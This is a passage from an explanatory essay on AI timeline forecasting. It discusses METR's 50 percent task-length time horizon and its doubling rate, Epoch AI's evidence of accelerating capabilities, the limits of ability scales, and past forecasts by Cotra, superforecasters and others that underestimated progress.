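Many timelines also rely on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

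METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is almost the rate of the 100-day claim.

The forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 20 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, later models would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in about 11 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 24. With a doubling time of seven months, reaching those horizons would take about 22 and 47 months.

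*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been moving a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning, and that share cannot grow forever. The spurt in Internet traffic ended for a similar reason, since each new subscriber could join only once.

Progress on other measures also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's estimates show no matching jump in the growth of training compute, although it has limited data for this period. This pattern fits poorly with the slowdown model, in which task length and compute grow in proportion.

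METR is a better source for this trend than UUNET was for traffic, because it has no models to sell and other researchers can test released models themselves. The larger problem is that test results, like network capacity, show what is possible under good conditions, and useful work can lag far behind, as uplift did in early 2026. A model may complete a tidy, checkable 20-hour task and still fail at a messier job that takes a person an afternoon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the tasks are in software engineering, while people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

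Even a perfect measurement of task length would not settle how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units like a thermometer's. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller step in ability than going from 20 hours to 40. The same objection applies to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, because "twice as fast" depends on the scale. A measure of ability is closer than compute to what forecasters care about, but it lacks fixed units like terabytes and FLOP, which mean the same thing every year.

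### Errors in the other direction

Even if AI timelines depended entirely on compute forecasts, errors in those forecasts would make the timelines too short only if they overstated growth. Several prominent AI forecasts have instead underestimated progress. Cotra expected a yearly percentage improvement in algorithms less than a third as large as Epoch AI later measured. The AI Futures Project was surprised by the speed-up of November 2026, even though its forecast dates were among the earliest.

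Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, greatly underestimated how fast spending on AI training would grow. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their median forecasts with Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' figures implied that the cost of the largest training run would double about every eight years. Cottier and colleagues later found that it was doubling about every nine and a half months.

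*AI 2027* is an exception to the pattern of forecasts that were too slow, since progress on most of its measures was behind its schedule through July 2026. Even where past forecasts were too slow, that doesn't prove current ones are. In 1990, telephone carriers expected traffic to grow about 10 percent a year, but before the decade ended, much of their industry was planning for tenfold annual growth.
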